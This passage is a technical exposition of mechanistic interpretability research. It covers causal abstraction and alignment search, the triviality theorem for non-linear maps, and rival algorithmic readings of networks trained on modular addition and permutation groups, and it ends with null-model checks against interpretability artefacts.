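Harding's three criteria apply to B₂ if A₃ and A₄ stand for two facial expressions. In normal runs B₂ is 1 exactly when the expressions match, so it carries information about whether they match, and the circuit uses that information to reach the right answer. B₂ can also misrepresent the faces. If both are smiling but a researcher sets B₂ to 0, the circuit treats them as different and gives the wrong answer, provided B₁ is correct.

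Geiger and colleagues suggest that the network's units inherit the content of the variable they correspond to, so h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the expressions match. Setting h₃ to 1 when all four inputs are 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.01, which changes the answer from yes to no. They take the contents of the inputs and the output for granted. The same circuit would work just as well if A₃ and A₄ stood for two arrows, so the algorithm alone doesn't show that h₃ and h₄ represent anything about faces.

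Misrepresentation is harder to establish when a network follows an algorithm imperfectly. Suppose a network behaves like the circuit except that it treats one pair of different faces as identical. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents those faces, but a researcher could also write an exception for that pair into B₂. The revised circuit would then describe the network perfectly, and by that standard the network would have made no mistake.

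This is Fodor's disjunction problem applied to algorithms. Geiger and colleagues conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some abstractions over others that may be more accurate. They mention two possible reasons to prefer the original circuit. A larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, or simpler algorithms might generally predict behaviour better.

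### Searching for an alignment

Trained networks are seldom as tidy as the hand-built one. According to Geiger and colleagues, an earlier study trained networks on the same-or-different task and couldn't match the circuit's variables with separate sets of units. The match appeared only after a rotation of the activation space. To see why a rotation can help, suppose two units mix the variables:

u₁ = 0.6B₁ + 0.8B₂
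u₂ = −0.8B₁ + 0.6B₂

Patching either unit alone changes both variables. But 0.6u₁ − 0.8u₂ equals B₁, and 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂ equals B₂, so a researcher can change only B₁ by patching along the direction (0.6, −0.8), or only B₂ by patching along (0.8, 0.6).

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced an automatic way to find such directions, called distributed alignment search. Before then, researchers had tried out hand-picked alignments one by one. The search works as follows:

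1. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer, and a number of directions for each variable.
2. They draw pairs of base and source inputs, and run the algorithm with the variable's value transferred from source to base. This gives a predicted answer for each pair.
3. They patch the network along the current directions, which form the rows of a matrix Q:

   h_patched = h_base + QᵀQ(h_source − h_base)

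4. They adjust Q by gradient descent to make the predicted answers more probable. The network and the algorithm stay fixed.

With a single row, this is the one-direction patch Makelov and colleagues studied, and their warning about directions the network does not normally use applies here too.

Researchers then test the result on new pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = experiments in which the network gives the predicted answer / all experiments

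If yes and no are equally common, guessing scores 50%. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) used 10,000 interventions to train the rotation and 1,000 to validate and test it. It repeated the search with different numbers of directions per variable.

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of an algorithm. In general, researchers apply an invertible function φ to both activations, replace some entries of φ(h_base) with those of φ(h_source), and use the inverse of φ to turn the result back into an activation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation, or even linear. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one map can align the same network and algorithm.

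### The triviality theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no two inputs produce the same activation.
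3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation would make the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof builds a map that accounts for the entire match between the network and the algorithm. Since the inputs can be listed and each has its own activation, the map can recode the activations so that each entry alone identifies the whole input. The entry assigned to B₂ then determines the value of B₂, along with everything else about the input.

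Patching this entry from a source into a base gives a combination of two serial numbers that no ordinary run produces. The map can therefore turn the combination back into any activation that isn't already taken, and it uses one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. By the third assumption, such an activation exists. The alignment succeeds whatever the network does with B₂ in normal runs, because the correct answer for each combination is built into the map. Researchers had a similar worry about large probes, which can learn a task by themselves.

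The second assumption matters a great deal because a network that discards information limits which algorithms researchers can align with it. The hand-built network violates this assumption, since the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both set all its hidden units to 0. The second and fourth objects match in the first input but not in the other, so no map, however complex, could recover the rival circuit's variable from the hidden layers.

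Large networks may offer less of this protection. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights keep all inputs distinct with probability 1, though the proof ignores the limited precision of computers. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small network they had trained and found that no two produced the same activation.

### Flexible maps in practice

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest worked with single units, the next with rotations, and the most complex were reversible neural networks, which can compute non-linear functions and their inverses.

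Their first experiments used the same-or-different task, with each object given as a list of four numbers. The network had three layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the interchange-intervention accuracy for the three-gate circuit fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons in that form. But accuracy was almost perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so the conclusion about where the network holds a variable depended on the kind of map.

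In the best of five runs, the most complex maps also reached over 80% on a small network with random weights. The researchers tested the maps on inputs they had not used to train them.

The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a suitable map should exist if its assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why they hadn't found one. A non-linear map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1,280,000 it scored no more than 55% on the training data. The map was probably too small to learn such a complicated function. Inputs with the same pair of relations also had very similar activations, which made the individual objects hard to tell apart.

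For a more realistic test, the team used the same kind of name-tracking task as Makelov and colleagues. For example, after a text that introduces Juana and Kristi, a model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the algorithm outputs the other name. The team used four versions of Pythia with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task.

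Non-linear maps still reached 100% on untrained models of every size. For the largest model, the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps tracked the model's performance more closely and approached 100% only at the end of training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the maps themselves may also have produced part of that score.

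The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these results are not simply instances of it. An untrained model doesn't solve the task, so the algorithm can't be an exact abstraction of it, because the two disagree even without interventions. Yet the untrained model scored 100% on the patched runs. High interchange-intervention accuracy alone therefore can't show that a network carries out the algorithm. Researchers should at least also report how well the network does without interventions and how well the same kind of map does on an untrained copy.

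Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes in another way, but if they allow any map, the test excludes almost nothing. Geiger and colleagues give the example of small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear form, though they know of no causal variable encoded non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't justify this formally.

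### Putnam, Searle and minimal implementation

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) had raised a similar problem for physical systems. In a simple version of the argument, a computation is a series of states, such as P, Q, P. A clock shows 1:00, 1:01 and 1:02. If we map 1:00 and 1:02 to P and 1:01 to Q, the clock has carried out the computation. If there is no restriction on the mapping, almost any physical system with enough distinct states implements almost any computation.

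The usual reply, given by David Chalmers (1996), is that the parts of the physical system must match the parts of the computation and have the same causal relations among them. The clock fails this test because nothing in it would have changed if the computation had started from another state. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument. Its maps match parts with variables and predict the effects of interventions, so they satisfy the requirements meant to block Putnam's and Searle's arguments.

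One response is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones or to those that pick out "natural" parts. Another is to use a separate theory of content to decide which parts count as representations. Geiger and colleagues accept a minimal notion of implementation that requires neither. On their view, a network implements an algorithm if some suitable map exists, because such a map would let a researcher control the network in the algorithm's terms.

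They test this notion on a hypothetical circuit in which D₁ compares the first two objects, D₂ computes the final answer from all four objects in one step, and C copies D₂. Nothing uses D₁. The three-gate circuit is still an abstraction of this one if B₁ is defined as D₁ and B₂ as same(D₁, D₂). But to set B₁ to 0, a researcher has to fix D₁ at 0 and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that checks whether the last two objects differ, which amounts to rebuilding part of the circuit.

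Geiger and colleagues say that this circuit carries out the three-gate algorithm in the minimal sense. Many people would deny this, which they attribute to our idea of a good explanation. In their view, a claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true and still explain very little.

### Predicting behaviour on new variants

They argue that an explanation should also predict behaviour, because researchers observe only a small sample of what a system does, often want to know what it will do after further training, and usually study tasks without sharp boundaries. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces, and we say that she uses the three-gate algorithm. If she can tell up from down, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, because she only has to feed the arrows into the same comparison. If she fails, the variable we found represented at most sameness within a limited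 domain.

A researcher who tested the hand-built network only on objects coded with 0s and 1s would find that it agrees perfectly with the circuit, but it can fail on other whole numbers. For the pairs (3, 5) and (7, 6) it correctly answers yes, since the numbers differ within both pairs. But for (1, 0) and (200, 0) the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, so it wrongly answers no. It makes this error whenever one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's and neither difference is 0.

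Testing an alignment on new names can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that has not. Sutter and colleagues repeated the alignment for the largest Pythia model, using one set of names to train the map and a completely different set to test it. On the untrained model, even the complex maps now failed. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

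The test didn't settle which map is right, though, because both kinds of map passed it on the trained model. The new inputs also have to differ from the old ones in some relevant way. The complex maps for the random small network had scored over 80% on unseen inputs, but those inputs came from the same source as the training inputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that explanations of networks should capture how they generalise. This requirement makes the standard stricter, but whether an explanation meets it then depends on which variants the researcher chooses. Geiger and colleagues accept this dependence and expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between tasks and kinds of system. They think an algorithm will predict new behaviour only if its variables match parts the system itself relies on.

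### A test of the prediction criterion

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) examined whether knowing a model's algorithm helps predict when the model will be wrong. They mainly used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and five tasks, including name tracking and judging whether a price lies between two limits. For each task, they used distributed alignment search on ordinary inputs to locate the algorithm's variables. They then changed details in the inputs that should make no difference, such as the currency sign.

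Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes the variable on a new input, such as a sentence with names from another language. The researchers take the part of that sentence's activation that encodes whether the answer is the first or the second name, and patch it into several familiar sentences that the model completes correctly. They then check whether the model gives the names that the algorithm predicts. The more often it does, the more confident they are that its answer to the new sentence is correct.

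They compared this with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained to recognise correct answers from the activation at the last token of the prompt. Each score in the table is again a ranking probability, here the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one (0.5 for guessing). The table shows the best of four versions of the confidence measure.

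| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, different language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
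| Following instructions, rephrased prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

On the original price questions, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. A researcher who tested only those questions would have preferred the probe, but it lost most of its usefulness when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of ten such changes, and it improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

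The advantage came partly from where in the activation the probe was trained. When the names were in another language, a probe trained on the part of the activation that encodes the algorithm's variable scored 0.806, while one trained on the rest scored 0.541. Both kinds of probe learned from the same labels, so the difference supports the idea that information the model uses predicts its behaviour better than information it merely contains.

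The method worked best where researchers knew the algorithm well. It was a slightly worse predictor than the model's confidence (0.785 against 0.810) on unaltered multiple-choice questions, which ranged from abstract algebra to international law and shared little besides their format. Huang and colleagues think this is because they had only a very incomplete algorithm for the task.

They also compared the scores with interchange-intervention accuracy. Directions with higher accuracy generally predicted the model's errors better, but this pattern did not hold as accuracy approached 100%. Some directions in early layers controlled the output almost perfectly but were poor predictors of whether an answer would be right, probably because the model computes those variables easily even when it later makes a mistake. When two alignments have similar accuracy, Huang and colleagues would prefer the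 one that predicts errors better.

The study used only linear alignments, so it doesn't show how well an unrestricted map would have done. The experiment with new names comes closer to comparing the two kinds of map, but it covers only one model and one task. A more direct test of the reply to the triviality theorem would need to compare linear and non-linear maps on the same prediction task and include untrained networks as a control.

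## A mechanism read in several ways: networks trained on modular addition and group composition

Small networks trained on arithmetic are among the easiest networks to study, because researchers know the task exactly, can run every possible input, and can inspect every weight. Even so, several teams have examined nearly identical networks since 2023 and described different algorithms.

### Addition on a clock face

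A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. This is addition modulo 12, which adds the numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 12. A clock represents the numbers as angles. Each hour is 30°, so 10 and 3 are 300° and 90°. Together they make 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is 1 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised these pairs. Only after about 10,000 passes through them did it answer the other pairs correctly, a delayed jump known as grokking. According to Nanda and colleagues, the finished network works like the clock:

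1. It turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It combines the two points using the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is right.

On the clock face, 10 is the point (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is the point (0, 1). Step 2 gives a first coordinate of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a second coordinate of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The result, (0.87, 0.5), is the point at 30°.

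The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2. With only a frequency of 1, they would score 1 and 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order.

Several measurements fit this account. The network's initial encoding of the numbers contained waves at only six frequencies, including these five. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer, sines and cosines of a single frequency and their products explained over 85% of each neuron's variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the output scores.

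Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the computation. If their account is right, the output depends on ten directions in the feed-forward activations, one sine and one cosine for each frequency. When they kept only these directions, the loss halved. When they removed only these directions, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

This is good evidence that the network uses these waves, but weaker evidence about step 2, because a network can compute the sum of two points on a circle in more than one way.

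### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a second way that networks can do modular addition. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a variant whose attention was constant. Both represented the numbers as points on circles. The ordinary network seemed to follow the clock procedure, which multiplies the coordinates of the two points being added. The variant seemed to average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. They called this the pizza procedure.

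Three sums on the clock face show how it works:

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the average | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 + 8 | 150° and 240° | 195° | 0.71 |

All three sums equal 1, and their averages lie on one line through the centre. Doubling the angle of either direction along that line gives 30°, the angle for 1. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the pizza. A network can approximately double an angle with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values.

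The procedure fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The averages for 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 both fall on the centre, although the answers are 2 and 4. The two scoring formulas reflect this difference:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))
pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance in the table's last column. Pizza networks compensate for this factor by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

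Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how the output score Q responds to small changes in the encodings E of the two numbers:

gradient symmetricity = average cosine similarity of ∂Q/∂E_a and ∂Q/∂E_b

A procedure that only adds the two inputs' encodings responds identically to a change in either one, which gives a gradient symmetricity of 1. A procedure that multiplies them responds differently to each, just as the slope of x × y is y when x changes and x when y changes. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is low if the score depends mainly on a − b, as in the pizza formula.

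| Measure | Typical clock | Typical pizza | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | below 1 | close to 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

They also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and fitted both formulas to its scores. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, but the clock formula still explained 75%. A formula can fit fairly well even if it describes the wrong procedure, so researchers need to compare it with a rival.

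When Zhong and colleagues gradually mixed ordinary attention into constant attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and some appeared to combine the two. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

### Permutations and a second meaning of "representation"

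Modular addition and rearranging objects are both group operations. If four cards are in the order 1 2 3 4, swapping the first and third gives 3 2 1 4, and then reversing the row gives 4 1 2 3. Doing the steps in the opposite order gives 4 3 2 1 and then 2 3 4 1, so their order matters.

A permutation is a rearrangement of a set of objects, and composing two permutations means doing one after the other. The permutations of a set form a group because composing two of them always gives another, composition is associative, one permutation changes nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations of five objects form the group S₅. A network trained on S₅ receives two permutations and must output their composition.

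In group theory, a "representation" is a rule ρ that assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying matrices matches composing elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). This sense of the word has no connection to content or misrepresentation, so such a rule is called a matrix representation here to avoid confusion. It is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. Rotations of a circle are an example, so each of Nanda and colleagues' frequencies corresponds to a matrix representation of modular addition.

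### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use the same algorithm for every finite group. In this algorithm, the network encodes its inputs a and b as matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the entries on the diagonal. The trace is highest when ab equals c, because the product is then the identity matrix.

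For S₅, the most important matrix representation is the four-dimensional standard representation. Its trace is the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, minus one. If c is right, all five objects stay in place and the score is 4. If c differs from the right answer by one swap, three stay in place and the score is 2.

In a network trained on S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found that the input weights consisted almost entirely of two matrix representations, the standard one and one that records whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. These also explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the directions for the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, while removing those for ρ(a) and ρ(b) had no effect. But the ρ(ab) directions explained only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons concerned, and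 Chughtai and colleagues did not describe in detail how ReLU units multiply four-dimensional matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations in S₅ that leave the first object in place. Composing all of its members with one other permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 that move the first object to the second place. Stander and colleagues found that each input's contribution to a neuron was nearly constant within such cosets.

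Suppose a neuron helps decide whether two permutations, one after the other, move the object in place 1 to place 5. The first permutation moves the object to some place, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on whether that is place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second permutation moves the object from some place to place 5, and the neuron receives the negative of the value for that place. If both places are 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If the places are 1 and 2, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron fires, which rules out every answer that moves the object from place 1 to place 5. ReLU also turns negative sums into 0, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. Checking all 25 pairs of starting and ending places is enough to identify any permutation in S₅.

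To find the right subgroup for each neuron, Stander and colleagues divided the sum of its variances within the cosets by its overall variance. Over 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below 0.000001. Removing the others did not affect accuracy in 126 of 128 networks trained on S₅. They then changed the networks in ways for which the coset account makes clear predictions:

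| Change | Prediction | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the weights for the first and second input | fails | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | fails | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | still works | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | still works | 100% |

The last change also reduced the loss from 0.000002 to less than a millionth of that. This drop makes sense if a neuron only needs to separate zero from non-zero sums, but Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account does not predict it. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the one-dimensional even-or-odd case. They think the output scores resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that contain both ab and c.

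### A proof of accuracy as a test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (a different team from the one that replied to Makelov and colleagues) looked for a stricter test in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input.

Their method turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

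1. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer's score is above the best wrong answer's in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most that the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this lead.
4. It counts the input as proved correct if the lead is greater than the possible reduction.

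If the lead is 10 and the possible reduction is 3, the real network must be right. If the possible reduction is 12, the network may still be right, but the program can't be used to prove it. A bad explanation can therefore weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Testing the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations also gives a guarantee, so an explanation is useful for this purpose only if it gives one faster.

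Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network because it leaves too much unspecified, including the values a neuron assigns to the cosets. They report no separate figure for the matrix account, but say they could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. They object that the matrix account treats the multiplication done by ReLU units as a black box.

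Their own explanation combines the two. The matrices of the standard representation only shuffle a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. (For permutations of four objects, the equivalent set is the corners of a tetrahedron.) The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors b and b′, and the score of a candidate z for inputs x and y is

score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

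where a is a fixed vector and the sum covers all 25 pairs. Because the matrices only shuffle the vectors, one can relabel them so that the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z is right. Every pair then subtracts something from the score in proportion to how similar its two vectors are. The largest subtractions would come from pairs in which both vectors are the same, but for those the ReLU term is 0. This is roughly why the right answer comes out on top. It also makes the proof fast, because if the idealised network is right for one input, it is right for all of them.

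This explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in an average of 0.75 seconds compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. For about half of the networks, however, the guarantee was 0%. Many of these differed from the explanation in ways that Wu and colleagues could identify, such as missing pairs of vectors.

Wu and colleagues also proved that a neuron's input weights have the form they describe if and only if the weights belong to one matrix representation, as Chughtai described, and are constant on cosets, as Stander described. Each earlier description was therefore correct about half of the pattern. The new account also explains why networks learn the standard matrix representation more often than another four-dimensional one, which needs a set of at least ten vectors and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

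The team repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account cannot fit and got results in the same direction as before. An explanation can therefore correctly predict the effects of several interventions and still be wrong. A high guarantee from the proofs is strong evidence for an explanation, but a correct explanation can still get a guarantee of 0% if the program makes overly pessimistic assumptions about whatever the explanation does not specify.

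In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly explain this pattern. They proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible matrix representation (or a pair of closely related ones). Within that representation, the weights take the form aᵀρ(g)b, the same general form that Wu and colleagues had found. The proof covers two-layer networks trained on every pair, with squaring in place of ReLU, and does not require the vectors to belong to a shuffled set.

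### One algorithm at a coarser level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reopened the question of whether the clock and the pizza are different by treating them as two versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means the sum could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

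McCracken and colleagues argue that neurons of one frequency narrow the answer down to an approximate coset, a set of numbers to which they respond similarly but not identically, and that the network combines several frequencies to single out one number. They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their counts from trained networks fit this well. In many networks with one to four layers, they could also replace neurons with simple waves without losing accuracy. The idea links modular addition to Stander and colleagues' cosets, but McCracken's team did not test groups between these two cases.

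This account is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' results, because one general algorithm can have different detailed versions. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the two kinds of network differ in substance. They studied all the neurons of one frequency together instead of one at a time. Before ReLU, a typical neuron in the first feed-forward layer computes

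cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ and φ′ are equal for each neuron, the neurons together contain only the sum of the two points on the circle, as in the pizza procedure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this pattern in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Two directions explained over 99% of the variance, and the activations formed a filled disc, whereas the clock procedure would give a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks with ordinary or constant attention had similar patterns.

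This is strong evidence that the first feed-forward layer of a supposed clock network works much more like the pizza procedure than researchers had thought, but the networks still differ. In the team's data, gradient symmetricity differed strongly between the two kinds of attention, although it could not classify every network. Some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contained a term that depends directly on a + b, as expected from the clock procedure.

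Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe all these networks as computing the same map from pairs of points on a circle to single points. Adding two angles is such a map, so at this level of detail the description implies little more than that the networks add correctly. It becomes informative only when it includes the steps in between. In terms of causal abstraction, a network can carry out both a general algorithm and a more detailed one, so researchers who say that two networks use the same algorithm need to state the level of detail.

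The choice of mathematical description can also make an algorithm look more complicated than it is. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to need waves of nearly every frequency, which suggested a different and messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to describing the networks with waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if one writes numbers as powers of the same number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When described with waves suited to these exponents, the transformer in the study used only a few frequencies, much like a clock.

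### What changed each reading

Most of the original measurements have held up, except for the matrix products, which Stander and colleagues could not find. Later teams mainly showed that the measurements also fitted another algorithm, or that the measurements left out how neurons work together.

| Reading | Main evidence | Left open | Test that changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock (Nanda and colleagues) | waves of a few frequencies; effects of removing them | how the network combines the two numbers | comparing networks with ordinary and constant attention |
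| Clock and pizza as separate procedures (Zhong and colleagues) | output scores and gradient symmetricity | what the neurons of one frequency compute together | examining those neurons as a group |
| Matrix multiplication (Chughtai and colleagues) | weights made up of two matrix representations; effects of removing ρ(ab) | how ReLU units multiply matrices | checking each neuron for cosets |
| Cosets (Stander and colleagues) | constant contributions within cosets; targeted interventions | the values assigned to cosets and how neurons combine | calculating guaranteed accuracy |
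| Shuffled vectors (Wu and colleagues) | high guarantees for nearly half of the networks | most of the other networks | none so far |

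## Artefacts: explanations that appear where there is nothing to explain

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations.

The mistake was failing to correct for the number of statistical tests. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If a researcher tests 10,000 volumes that contain only noise and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, she can expect about 500 false discoveries. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.0005%.

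*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes the same kind of check for neural networks. Researchers run their whole method on a null model, a system they know lacks the mechanism in question. If the method still returns an explanation, that explanation is an artefact. The usual null model is the same network with random weights, because it has learned nothing.

### A random BERT that seems to recognise opinions

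The paper's demonstration used a copy of BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. At every layer, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and found the directions along which these averages varied most. Some of these directions correlated with the labels at the 5% significance level. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for the number of tests, and they don't expect the correlations to survive such a correction.

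They also trained a simple probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted the labels better than chance. This need not be a statistical accident, because random weights generally keep different inputs distinct, so the probe can learn that "wonderful" and "dull" tend to occur in different kinds of review. The activations therefore contain real information that did not come from BERT's training.

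To measure what training adds, the paper compares a trained network's score with the scores of many random copies:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just below 0.05.

The researchers applied this test to three probing experiments, each with 100 random copies. With 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers do carry information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of each word, which random layers also preserve.

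In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. This fell to about 38% by the last of the random layers, and probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better. The trained layers therefore add something, but much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings. Because training also produced the embeddings, this comparison measures the contribution of the layers rather than of training as a whole.

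### Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to the output, such as the beak in a photograph classified as "bird". When Adebayo and colleagues (2018) randomised a network's weights, some maps still looked plausible. A map that outlines the bird whatever the weights are can't explain how the trained network recognised the bird.

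The same check has since raised doubts about how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three versions that had random weights. In another control, they kept the trained weights but gave the model new random numbers every time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent embedding.

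The researchers used a language model to score the autoencoders' features automatically. The model read the passages that activated a feature most strongly and described what they had in common. It then received passages with some words marked, and used its description to judge whether the marked words activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranked a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

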